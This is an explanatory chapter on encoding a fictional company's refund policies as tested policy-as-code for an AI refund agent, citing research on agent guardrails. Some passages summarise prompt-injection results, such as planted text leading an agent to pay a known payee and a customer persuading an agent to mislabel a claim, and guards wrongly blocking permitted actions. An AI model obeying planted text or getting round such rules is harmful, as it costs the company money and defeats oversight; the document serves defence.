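The invented company's rule on repeat damage claims is now written down: "Send a damage refund to staff if the household has made at least three damage claims in the past 180 days, including this one." The one exception is when the carrier recorded the damage to all the parcels. An engineer has to turn this into code. At first the result will only appear as a note on the reviewer's screen, but she writes the code to return a full decision so that the gateway can apply it later.

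### Finding the facts

The rule governs `issue_refund`, which takes two arguments, the order number and the amount. The engine can't determine from these whether the customer is reporting damage, how often the household has claimed before or what the carrier recorded, so that information has to come from outside the call.

To learn the type of refund, the engineer has the gateway use the order number to find the form on which the customer made the claim. Adding a `reason` argument for the agent to fill in would be quicker, but if the agent wrote "late delivery" on a damage claim, by mistake or because a customer persuaded it to, the rule would not be applied. The gate that Yu and colleagues built has a similar safeguard: it accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims.

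She lists the outside facts for this rule and for two others:

| Fact | Who supplies it | Oldest acceptable value | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Claims system | Recorded with this claim | Send to staff |
| Household's damage claims in 180 days | Claims system | Live, including this claim | Send to staff |
| Carrier recorded all the damage | Carrier's tracking service | One hour | Ignore the exception |
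| Account is under fraud review | Fraud team's database | One minute | Hold the refund |
| Refunds to this customer without review in the past 24 hours | Payment ledger | Live | Send to staff |

The acceptable age of a fact depends on how quickly it changes and which actions an outdated value could wrongly allow. According to Sasidharan and colleagues, PayPal's gateway reads an employee's reporting line from a cache and falls back on a snapshot distributed with the rules. That is sensible for reporting lines, but a cached refund total would miss a refund the agent paid a minute ago.

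"Refunds so far today" also needs a definition of "today". PayPal uses one fixed time zone for all its budget periods. The invented company counts the past 24 hours instead, because with calendar days a customer could collect one refund just before midnight and another just after.

### Missing facts

Yu and colleagues distinguish prohibitions, which block a call while a condition holds, from preconditions, which block it until a condition holds. If a fact is missing, a prohibition has no effect, as in Cedar, but a precondition still blocks the call. Their compiler therefore gives preconditions priority over prohibitions for confirmations and authorisations.

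The engineer writes the rule on repeat claims the same way, as a list of reasons to let a refund pass:

```
package refunds.repeat_claims

default decision := "requires_approval"

decision := "allow" if {
  input.facts.claim_type in {"late_delivery", "return"}
}

decision := "allow" if {
  input.facts.damage_claims_180d >= 1
  input.facts.damage_claims_180d < 3
}

decision := "allow" if {
  input.facts.carrier_confirmed_all == true
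}
```

If the claims system doesn't respond and the count is missing, the second block fails and the refund goes to staff unless another block applies. The line with `>= 1` keeps an empty count from passing as "fewer than three", which would otherwise happen because Rego ranks `null`, the usual marker for an empty value, below every number. The line doesn't exclude any valid count, since the count includes the current claim and is therefore at least 1.

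"Allow" here means only that this rule doesn't deny the request or require review. The gateway applies the strictest result from all the rules. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) uses the same order, with denial strictest, then review, then permission. Its design also sends a request to a person if required evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. It needs at least one acceptable item of each required type, so ten weak documents can't replace one approved change record.

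A fact can also be missing because a rule looks for it in the wrong place. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a prohibition checked an argument called `recipient`, but some of the tools it governed had no such argument, so the rule never fired on those tools. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 cases. After the compiler switched the rule to a broader condition, none succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Repairing a rule that doesn't fire can therefore disrupt as much work as adding a new one, so the repaired version needs its own trial in shadow mode.

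### Code, classifier or person

Not every sentence in the handbook can become code. The engineer and the rules' owners sort them by what it takes to decide a case:

| Sentence | Who or what decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds never total more than the customer paid | Code | The ledger has both amounts |
| Customers must report damage within a reasonable time | Code, after the owner picks a number | Only the number of days matters |
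| The agent must not promise more than the policy allows | Classifier, with staff reading what it flags | A promise can take any wording |
| Staff should look at unusual refunds | Partly code, partly a person | "Unusual" covers several different things |
| The customer's account should fit the evidence | Person | The relevant facts differ in every case |

A rule that uses a word such as "reasonable" or "unusual" may belong in code or with a person. To decide which, the team writes ten borderline cases and asks two reviewers, separately, for a decision on each and the fact that decided it. For "a reasonable time", both reviewers always name the days since delivery, and their decisions change somewhere between 14 and 21 days. The rule's owner chooses 14, and the code compares the days since delivery with that limit. For "a reasonable explanation", the reviewers name the photograph in one case,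 the customer's tone in another and the weather in a third. No threshold can replace that judgment, so a person still makes the decision.

"Unusual" can mean several things, which need different checks. An unusual amount could mean more than three times the typical refund for that product, which code can calculate. Detecting unusual wording, such as a message that contains instructions for the agent, needs a classifier with a measured error rate. Staff handle anything these checks don't cover.

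Turning a vague idea into code too early produces a rule that enforces something other than what was intended. Yu and colleagues wanted to block payments the user hadn't requested, but their check counted any payment to a known payee as requested. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent sent money to a known payee because planted text had told it to. *PolicyGuard* reports a similar problem in another system's published airline policy, which searches conversations for listed words and misses the same idea when it is worded differently.

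An audit by Yu and colleagues suggests that leaving every check to a language model also has drawbacks. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, to judge 160 calls against the clauses that their hand-written checker covered. It disagreed with the checker 77 times. In 30 of those cases, the model was wrong about something that could be settled from the records. For instance, it declared a booking made 23 hours earlier too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 disagreements came from different interpretations of the policy, mostly over whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes. Code should do the arithmetic, and the rule's owner has to settle the interpretation before anyone writes the code.

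When a rule needs interpretation, a model may come closer to human judgement than fixed rules do. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues compared the two on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation. Two people labelled the cases independently and agreed on every one. An open model with 31 billion parameters matched their answers more closely than the deterministic engines did, and the engines were more cautious.

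Rules that leave the decision to a person still need code to stop the call and wait for an answer. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the agent writes a short program, and the software scans it for sensitive tools before running it and pauses if it finds one. If several approval rules match, the one with the highest priority applies, so a team using this design has to make sure a lenient rule never outranks a strict one.

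Written rules that require an action, such as "Always send the return label", are harder to turn into code because a policy engine can only block calls. *PolicyGuide* (2026) handles these rules by tracking each request's progress through its workflow and prompting the agent to complete missing steps.

### Letting a language model write the first draft

The company has perhaps forty sentences that could become code, and a language model can draft the code for all of them in an afternoon. The published systems differ mainly in how they check the drafts.

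In Amazon's AgentCore, a user describes a rule in plain English and the service produces candidate rules in Cedar. AWS says the service validates them against the list of tools and arguments, then uses automated reasoning to identify rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or invalid. AWS gives no accuracy figures. The user has to name any custom fields from the login token in the prompt. Cedar also has no regular expressions. The rule on repeat claims would fail validation until the company declared the claim count as an argument, which is a good reason to list the facts first. An error such as `< 500` for "500 dollars or less" would probably pass these checks, because the resulting rule is valid and hardly more restrictive than the intended one.

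*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) also uses a model to draft Cedar policies from an agent's prompt, its tool definitions and the organisation's policy documents. Ordinary code then checks the draft's syntax and argument names and looks for rules that contradict each other. A second critic also reviews the draft, and the model tries again using the feedback from both.

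*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz et al., 2025) describes IBM's approach, which produces Python functions called ToolGuards. A model first finds the passages in a policy document that apply to each tool and writes examples of requests that follow or break them. If a program couldn't check a rule from the tool's arguments, the conversation or earlier calls, the model sets the rule aside and writes an explanation for a human expert. Another step turns the examples into tests and rewrites each function until it passes them or the limit on attempts is reached.

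Zwerdling and colleagues measured both steps on a simulated airline with 14 tools. The best model, GPT-4o, found 77% of the relevant passages, and 88% of the passages it selected were relevant. When the researchers added unrelated retail policies to the document, the score combining these two measures fell from 0.80 to 0.65. Missing passages matter more than wrong ones, because an expert can quickly delete a wrong suggestion but has to reread the whole document to find an omission.

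They then ran the finished functions against 61 tests that people had written. With a passage list prepared by hand, GPT-4.1's functions passed 82% of the tests on average, with individual tools ranging from 54% to 100%. With the automatic list, the average was 75%. Failures were more common on requests that complied with the policy, often because the function crashed when it called code that didn't exist. At the invented company, such errors would block customers who were owed money.

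The guards still raised the agent's success rate from 45% to 68.5% on 22 tasks in which the customer asked for something the policy forbids. All of these results come from one benchmark and from models weaker than today's, so current models may well do better. *PolicyGuard* also reports that the guards it examined received no conversation history, although the IBM paper lists that history as an input. A team should check whether a guard receives it before relying on the guard to verify a customer's consent. Langflow, a tool for building agents, includes ToolGuards and lets users review and edit the generated code before switching it on.

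In VeriGuard, by Miculicich and colleagues, a model drafts the rule as Python code, along with formal conditions the code must meet. The model lists ambiguities for the user to resolve, and if nobody answers, it picks the most plausible reading. VeriGuard then generates tests and runs a verifier, which either proves that the code meets the conditions or returns an error to guide the next draft.

VeriGuard's decisions were all correct on one access-control benchmark. On a second benchmark, which covers web tasks, its accuracy ranged from 95.1% to 97.2% depending on the model. It caught at least 99% of forbidden actions there, but with GPT-4.1 about one in eleven refusals blocked a permitted action. In a separate test with planted attacks, the first draft of the code alone cut the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%. Clarification and testing brought the rate to zero before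 the proof was added, so the test can't show whether the proof makes an agent safer. A language model fills in the rule's arguments at run time, so proven code will still give a wrong answer if the model misreads an amount.

ShieldAgent also extracts rules from policy documents. According to Yu and colleagues, it organises them into probabilistic circuits, and a language model reasons over these circuits while the agent works. This makes it more flexible with wording, but enforcement requires a model call.

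NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' own system, gives the drafting model much less freedom. People first prepare a vocabulary of conditions that code can evaluate, 34 of them for three kinds of business. The model can only connect a sentence in the policy to one of these conditions and to a set of tools. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps what a majority of the drafts contain. Plain code then looks for rules that can't work:

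| Defect in the draft | Airline, of 79 drafts | Retail, of 53 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every tool and nothing narrows it | 11 | 2 |
| It reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
| It demands confirmation for tools that only look things up | 5 | 0 |
| It blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |

When the researchers switched off all the checks on a separate set of drafts, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. With the checks on, agents under the compiled airline rules completed 47.6% of tasks, compared with 42.8% under 16 human-written rules.

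Missing rules are the harder problem. NOMOS drew rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 violations that still got through in retail, 21 involved two clauses it had no rule for. A reviewer who reads only the finished rules won't notice a missing one, so the invented company prints the handbook with every sentence marked as handled by code, a classifier or a person, or as not yet assigned.

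### Proving things about a rule

Tests check the requests that somebody thought of. Formal analysis treats a rule as a mathematical statement and reasons about every possible request at once. To find out whether two sets of rules agree, a program called a solver searches for a request *r* on which they differ:

$$\exists r:\ P_1(r) \neq P_2(r)$$

Suppose an engineer tidies the refund rule and types `< 10000` where the old version had `<= 10000`. The solver returns a request on which the two versions disagree, a refund of exactly 10,000 cents. If the solver instead proves that no such request exists, the versions agree on every request the schema permits. A similar search finds rules that can never fire and so give no protection, such as a prohibition on refunds that are both above 10,000 cents and below 5,000.

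*AutoCedar* (2026) uses proofs to guide a model that writes Cedar policies. Its benchmark has 221 tasks, each with a prose description and reference policies that set floors and ceilings. A floor contains requests that the finished policy must allow, and a ceiling contains the most it may allow. For the refund agent, a floor might be "20-dollar refunds on accounts in good standing" and a ceiling "nothing above 100 dollars without approval". A policy that stops at 60 dollars would satisfy both. The team would need another floor at exactly 100 dollars to rule out that policy.

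Proofs can also cover how rules combine. Millstone and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that the order in which rules match doesn't affect the result and that rules for a particular agent can't grant more than the data's owner allows. They use tests to check that the running code matches the mathematical model. With such a guarantee, finance could set a limit on refunds and let the support team write its own rules within it.

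Passing static checks does not establish that a rule matches what the organisation meant. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a telecoms policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time anyone should send one. The rule passed every static check because it was consistent, used real tools and could be triggered. The researchers found the reversal by replaying the rule over recorded conversations.

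Comparing rules with each other may not catch mistakes either. The airline policy prohibits modifying basic economy flights but lets passengers change cabin. NOMOS and the person who wrote the reference rules each produced a rule that blocked both, so a proof that the two rules agree would not have revealed the mistake. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that VeriGuard's proofs, too, are only as good as a person's check that the formal conditions match the intention.

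Checking rules one at a time also misses conflicts between them. NOMOS accepts two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other, even though together they stop everything.

### A test suite for refunds

The engineer takes her first tests from the examples in the rule's record, which come from reviewers rather than from the model that drafted the code. One test checks that a claim for a third broken lamp in five months goes to staff, and another checks that a second claim within a month does not.

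For the 100-dollar threshold, she expands the rule to cover other currencies and split refunds. The company has begun selling in Europe and Japan, and finance has set a separate limit for each currency so that the threshold doesn't move with exchange rates:

```
package refunds.threshold

limits := {"USD": 10000, "EUR": 9000, "JPY": 15000}

default decision := "requires_approval"

decision := "deny" if input.args.amount_cents <= 0

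decision := "allow" if {
  input.args.amount_cents > 0
  input.facts.unreviewed_24h >= 0
  input.args.amount_cents + input.facts.unreviewed_24h <= limits[input.facts.currency]
}

decision := "allow" if {
  input.args.amount_cents > 0
  input.facts.approved_cents == input.args.amount_cents
}
```

The gateway takes the currency from the original payment and keeps a separate 24-hour total for each currency. The yen has no cents in use, so for Japanese orders `amount_cents` holds whole yen, despite its name. These are the tests:

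| Case | Amount | Unreviewed in 24 hours | Currency | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the limit | 10,000 | 0 | USD | Allow |
| One cent over | 10,001 | 0 | USD | Approval |
| Negative amount | −5,000 | 0 | USD | Deny |
| Second half of a split 140-dollar refund | 7,000 | 7,000 | USD | Approval |
| Two refunds that reach the limit exactly | 3,000 | 7,000 | USD | Allow |
| Total absent | 2,000 | Absent | USD | Approval |
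| Total empty | 2,000 | `null` | USD | Approval |
| Larger number, smaller value | 12,000 | 0 | JPY | Allow |
| Smaller number, larger value | 9,500 | 0 | EUR | Approval |
| Currency without a limit | 2,000 | 0 | CHF | Approval |
| Staff approved 14,000 | 14,000 | 0 | USD | Allow |
| Staff approved 14,000, and the agent adds a zero | 140,000 | 0 | USD | Approval |

The original rule compared only the amount with 10,000 and looked for a matching approval. It fails seven of these twelve tests. Each row becomes a few lines of Rego, which OPA's test command runs whenever somebody changes a rule:

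```
test_second_half_of_split_refund if {
  decision == "requires_approval" with input as {
    "args": {"amount_cents": 7000},
    "facts": {"currency": "USD", "unreviewed_24h": 7000}
  }
}
```

To find gaps in the suite, the engineer breaks the rule one line at a time and checks that a test fails. Changing the last `<=` in the first "allow" block to `<` makes the first test fail. Deleting the line `unreviewed_24h >= 0` makes no test fail. That line guards against a negative total, which the ledger might produce if it booked a cancelled refund twice. Without it, a total of −7,000 would let a 140-dollar refund go out without review. She adds that case as the thirteenth test.

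These tests supply the 24-hour total by hand, so they can't show whether the gateway calculates it correctly. A second group of tests puts entries in a test ledger and sends requests through the whole gateway. They cover a refund on each side of midnight, two orders from one customer, a refund that the payment provider rejected (which shouldn't count) and one still in progress (which should). The claims system gets similar tests, including the case of three flats in one building from the rule's record.

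One of the ledger tests sends two refunds at the same moment for different orders from the same customer, and both go through. The gateway has been processing one call per order at a time, which doesn't protect a total that covers all of a customer's orders, so it has to process one refund per customer at a time instead.

The new limit will also affect some honest customers. For example, paying someone 9 dollars for postage and 95 dollars for late goods on the same day would require approval, so the team runs the rule in shadow mode before enforcing it.

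### Moving old checks to a new engine

Many companies already have rules in code, scattered through programs that people are reluctant to change. PayPal had its limits on models and spending in a Go program, and Sasidharan and colleagues describe how the team moved them to Open Policy Agent.

They first separated making decisions from gathering facts and acting on the results. The gateway collects the facts, such as the caller, the requested model and the amount already spent, and passes them to the engine as one document. The engine returns a decision, and a refusal includes the limit that caused it and when the caller may try again. The gateway, not the engine, updates counters and sends emails. Because the engine only decides, it can safely evaluate a request twice for comparison without charging anyone twice.

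The team then ran the old and new engines side by side behind a selector. They tested every combination of engine and enforcement mode, requiring both engines to make the same decisions, and also tested replacing rules while the system was running. PayPal also requires tests for every module of rules in production. Sasidharan and colleagues don't report how many differences they found.

At the invented company, the order system contains an old function that checks whether an order still qualifies for a refund. The engineer rewrites it in Rego and runs both versions on last month's orders. The results differ for 11 orders. Nine were placed late in the evening, and the old function counts days in the warehouse's time zone while the new rule uses universal time. For the other two, the old function rounds a discount up.

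It is safer to copy the old behaviour first, including the rounding error, than to declare the new version correct. She then switches engines only when the decisions match, and finance can correct the rounding later as a separate change. If complaints rise after the switch, the team knows that neither the time zone nor the rounding has changed. The comparison also has to include the reasons for each decision, because two engines can refuse the same refund on different grounds, and the customer would then get the wrong explanation.

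## Retiring manual checks and keeping the rules current

Staff at the invented company still confirm 200 refunds a day, which takes them ten hours. Tested rules now cover much of what they look for, so the company can hand over part of this work. It does so in three steps:

1. Staff and the rules both judge every refund over 100 dollars, and only the staff decision counts.
2. The rules let ordinary refunds through, and staff decide only the ones the rules refer to them.
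3. The rules also settle any kind of referred refund on which staff have always given the same answer, and staff check a random sample of refunds after payment.

Until now, the review screen has shown which conditions a refund meets. The company has to hide this information during the first step, because a reviewer who has just read "third damage claim in 180 days" can't give an independent answer.

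### Eighty disagreements in 2,000 refunds

The comparison runs for ten days and covers 2,000 refunds:

| | Reviewer approved | Reviewer refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rules passed the refund | 1,880 | 20 |
| Rules referred the refund | 60 | 40 |

The two sides agree on 1,920 refunds, or 96%. As with the approval log, a rule that passed everything would score higher, at 97%, and miss all 60 refusals. The 80 disagreements could include every refund the company should have refused.

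When a rule engine and people disagree, the direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues compared their rule engine with people on 150 cases. The two disagreed on 30, and each time the engine sent for review an action that people would have allowed. Those reviews would have wasted reviewers' time, but the engine let through nothing that people would have stopped.

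At the invented company, two people who took no part in the original decisions go through the 80 disagreements with the full record of each case:

| Cause | Rules referred, reviewer approved | Rules passed, reviewer refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rule error | 22: the customer corrected a claim form, and the rule counted a second claim | 4: one household used two accounts, and the rule counted them separately |
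| Reviewer error | 14: the reviewer hadn't opened the earlier claims | 5: the reviewer misread the delivery date |
| Missing fact | 24: the claims system didn't respond, so the rule referred the refund | 11: the photograph showed a different product |

The engineer fixes the rule errors and adds each one to the test suite. The 14 refunds that reviewers wrongly approved need no change to the rules. If the team assumed reviewers were always right, it would loosen the rules and lose 14 correct referrals. A more reliable connection to the claims system would fix most of the 24 cases in the last row. The other 11 need a person because no rule in the company's engine can judge a photograph.

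The costly mistakes are the 15 refunds that the rules passed but reviewers rightly refused (4 involving rule errors and 11 involving photographs). At about 130 dollars each, they would have cost the company about 1,950 dollars in ten days. The 46 needless referrals would have taken reviewers about two hours and twenty minutes, but an agreement percentage counts both kinds of mistake equally.

The reviewers weren't much better than the rules. If the 40 refunds that the reviewers and the rules both stopped were all bad, the sample contained 69 bad refunds. Reviewers refused 55 of them, and the rules would have referred 54.

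The comparison can't reveal a bad refund that both the reviewers and the rules missed, and they probably miss some of the same ones because the rules came from these reviewers. The company therefore has a third person check 300 of the 1,880 refunds that both passed. If that person finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of the 1,880, or about 19 refunds, could still be bad.

### Handing over one kind of refund at a time

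All 15 costly cases were damage claims, which make up 600 of the 2,000 refunds, so staff will keep deciding those claims. The other 1,400 refunds were for late deliveries and returns, and the rules referred every one that reviewers rightly refused. By the three-in-*n* bound, up to 0.21% of late-delivery and return refunds could be ones that the rules pass but a reviewer would rightly refuse. That is about two a week, or $270. Dropping manual review for these refunds would save nearly seven hours of reviewing a day.

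In the code, the handover is one more way for a refund to satisfy the 100-dollar threshold rule:

```
decision := "allow" if {
  input.args.amount_cents > 0
  input.facts.unreviewed_24h >= 0
  input.args.amount_cents + input.facts.unreviewed_24h <= 25000
  input.facts.currency == "USD"
  input.facts.claim_type in {"late_delivery", "return"}
}
```

Few refunds in the comparison were above 250 dollars or in another currency, so staff continue to handle those. Separate rules cover the other conditions, such as a recently changed email address, and can still refer a refund to staff.

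Each step needs its own evidence and its own reason to go back:

| Step | Evidence needed to start | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Both decide | The rules have passed their tests and a trial in shadow mode | A daily test request gives the wrong result |
| Staff decide referred refunds | In ten days, the rules passed nothing of this kind that staff rightly refused, and no law requires a person | The rules pass two bad refunds in a week, or referrals suddenly halve |
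| Staff audit a sample | For three months, staff gave the same answer on every referred refund of this kind | The audit finds two bad refunds in a month, or the agent, a tool or the business changes |

A reversal sends only the affected kind of refund back to full review, which takes seven extra hours of staff time a day. If the company has moved its reviewers to other work, it can't find those hours at short notice, so it should keep enough trained staff available for at least the first few months.

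The random sample should start on the first day of the second step, because otherwise nobody looks at what the rules let through. Checking ten refunds a day takes half an hour. If a month of 300 checks finds no bad refunds, up to 1% of the 4,200 refunds, or 42, could still be bad. Checking 40 a day lowers that to about ten, but takes two hours a day.

A small sample can take weeks to reveal a fault that affects few refunds. If a broken rule makes 2% of refunds bad, ten checks a day will find the first bad one after about five days on average. At 0.2%, it will take about 50 days. The gateway should pick the sample after payment, so that nobody can predict which refunds a person will check.

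Some of the time saved should go to the 1,800 smaller refunds that the agent issues each day without review.

### Reviews that the law keeps with a person

Some manual checks have to stay whatever the comparison shows. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring. The original Act describes oversight as people being able to understand, override and stop a system. They can do that without approving every decision, so an audit may be enough for some systems.

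These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force.

The Act generally applies to high-risk systems already in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Removing a human review in 2028 might count as a significant change, so a team should ask a lawyer first.

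A refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, but the EU's data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a 140-dollar refund may not have such an effect, but closing a customer's account for suspected fraud might.

California has a stricter rule for decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. From 1 July 2027, under the law set out in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to make these decisions. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other evidence, such as the employee's work or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output, the employer may not use it. The employee must also receive written notice that a person reviewed the decision.

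The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". A company whose agent recommends dismissals should therefore keep having a person review every case. A random audit would leave most dismissals without the corroboration the law requires.

The law could even affect the refund team, because comparing reviewers with the rules produces an error rate for each reviewer. If the invented company disciplined a reviewer in California mainly because of a score calculated from that data, it might have to meet these requirements.

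Another California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. When a law requires a review, the rule's record should name that law so that nobody removes the review to save time.

### How a correct rule goes wrong

A rule can stop working properly although nobody has edited it. At the invented company, four kinds of change could cause this:

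| Change | What goes wrong | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The old model asked for an order number first. The new one searches by email address, so a ban on such searches blocks hundreds of calls a day instead of a few. | Run saved customer requests through the new model in a test environment, then give it a small share of customers and count refusals per task |
| Changed tool definition | The refund tool keeps the argument `amount_cents` but now expects dollars. A 140-dollar refund arrives as 140, and the rule reads it as 1.40 dollars. | Check every rule against the new definition, then send the boundary tests through the gateway and compare the amount paid with the amount intended |
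| New agent | A sales agent for business customers starts to use the refund tool, and its ordinary refunds are 2,000 dollars. | Run the hard rules' tests under the new agent's identity, then give it its own trial in shadow mode |
| Changed business practice | The company starts paying ten dollars' compensation for late parcels, so a correct refund can exceed what the customer paid. | Have the rule's owner reread its record, replay last month's refunds with the compensation added, and return late deliveries to the first step for ten days |

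The changed unit is the most dangerous of these because nothing appears to break. If the tool's developers had renamed the argument instead, the rule would have found no amount and sent every refund to staff, and somebody would have noticed within the hour.

Software can detect some of these changes. Kaptein and colleagues propose registering each agent with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the agent's definition does. The policy engine recalculates the hash at the start of each task and compares it with the registered one. A new prompt or tool therefore requires a new registration, and the company can refuse to register an agent until it has passed the re-test.

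A hash of the agent's definition won't change when a provider updates the model behind an unchanged name, or when the company starts paying compensation. To catch model updates, the team can run a fixed set of customer requests every night and look for differences in the agent's calls. The team has to rely on people to catch business changes. Whoever approves a new refund offer should have to name the rules it affects, and each rule's owner should reread its record twice a year.

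At PayPal, the best model for a task can change within weeks, so re-tests have to be largely automatic. Sasidharan and colleagues describe two safeguards. The gateway counts request fields that its translation code can't classify, which warns engineers when a vendor changes its format. The company also writes access rules around the leader of an organisation instead of a list of teams, so when a team moves to another leader, its access updates without anyone editing a rule.

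### Who may change a rule

PayPal's business units can set their own spending caps for AI models. A unit's administrator submits a change, which under the standard procedure takes effect only after a platform administrator approves it. Nobody can approve their own request, and a rejection must include a comment. An approval can also be limited to the exact differences the approver read, so the system detects any later edit.

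Suppose finance at the invented company approves a limit of `25000` cents, and the engineer accidentally changes it to `250000` while tidying the file. If finance approved only a ticket called "raise refund limit", the wrong number goes live with a valid approval. The gateway rejects the file if the approval contains a hash of the approved text, because the edited text no longer matches the hash.

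PayPal's system also checks a new cap against all the active ones. For example, a monthly cap has to be higher than the weekly one. The system saves each policy change and its activity record in a single database transaction, so neither can exist without the other. Administrators can schedule a change for midnight in a chosen time zone, and requests that wait too long expire.

These controls are narrower than a refund agent needs. Sasidharan and colleagues describe approvals only for changes to business units' caps, and the platform can let some of those changes through automatically. They describe no second approver for the platform administrators' own changes. The fields they list for each request's usage record don't include a policy version, so a reviewer couldn't tell from that record alone which version of the rules blocked a request. The invented company requires every hard rule to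 be written by one person and approved by another.

The gateway's log already records which version of the rules was behind each decision, so if a customer complains in March about a refusal in November, the team can rerun the decision with the rules and facts from November. The system built by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues returns a hash of the whole rule set with each decision for this purpose. The gateway has to choose the version itself, because an agent that could request an older version could get around a newer prohibition.

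Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also suggest running saved cases through a new version of the rules before it goes live and listing every decision that changes. This list is probably more useful to an approver than the code, because a fraud manager who can't read Rego can still see that 14 of last month's refunds would now go out without review, and can open those cases. The researchers tested their system on constructed cases and a test service, so nobody knows yet how well approvers use such lists in practice.

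### Old exceptions and silent rules

Emergency exceptions at the invented company end after eight hours, but it also grants standing exceptions, such as letting a hotel chain receive refunds of up to 500 dollars without review. If the company grants two standing exceptions a month and none expires, it will have 48 after two years. Ending each one after 90 days would keep the number in force at about six.

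At PayPal, a user's promotion to a higher spending tier ends automatically, and early access to a new model has an end date. The gateway should check an exception's end date itself, because a calendar reminder may go to somebody who has left. Before renewing an exception, its owner looks at how many refunds relied on it. The test suite includes a request dated one day after the exception ends, and that request must go to staff.

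A rule that hasn't matched anything for six months may be broken, it may guard against something rare, or the agent may no longer be able to do what the rule forbids. The daily test request shows whether the rule is broken. If it works and the harm it guards against is severe, the company keeps it, because keeping it adds almost no overhead.

The team can delete a rule if the tool it governs no longer exists, or if analysis proves that another rule blocks everything it would block. Before deleting the rule, the team switches it back to logging without blocking for a month and lists the saved cases whose decisions would change without it.

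The team also removes tools the agent no longer uses, which makes some rules unnecessary. PayPal's gateway finds tools that a user's software keeps offering to a model but that the model never calls, and recommends removing them. These recommendations are meant to save money on the text the model processes, but a team could also use them to find rules it no longer needs.

### Reviewers who no longer review

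Automation can weaken the skills that people need when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained that operators get less practice because the machine handles ordinary work, yet they have to take over in the unusual situations that demand the most skill.

Later studies support part of this. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. Refund reviewing relies almost entirely on thinking skills.

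*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports a more recent case from medicine, involving 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterward, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without the tool. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop.

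At the invented company, damage claims keep reviewers in practice for that kind of refund, but they would get little practice at spotting bad refunds for late deliveries and returns. If 0.2% of those refunds are bad and staff check ten a day, the whole team will see one bad case every 50 days on average. New colleagues, who used to learn by watching, would have very few bad cases to learn from.

The company therefore extends its weekly test with known false claims to the audit, adding five cases a week. One day a month, a reviewer also spends seven hours deciding all 140 late-delivery and return refunds by hand, without seeing the rules' answers. This lets the team compare the reviewer's decisions with those of the rules. The reviewer may also notice a new kind of false claim that no rule covers yet.
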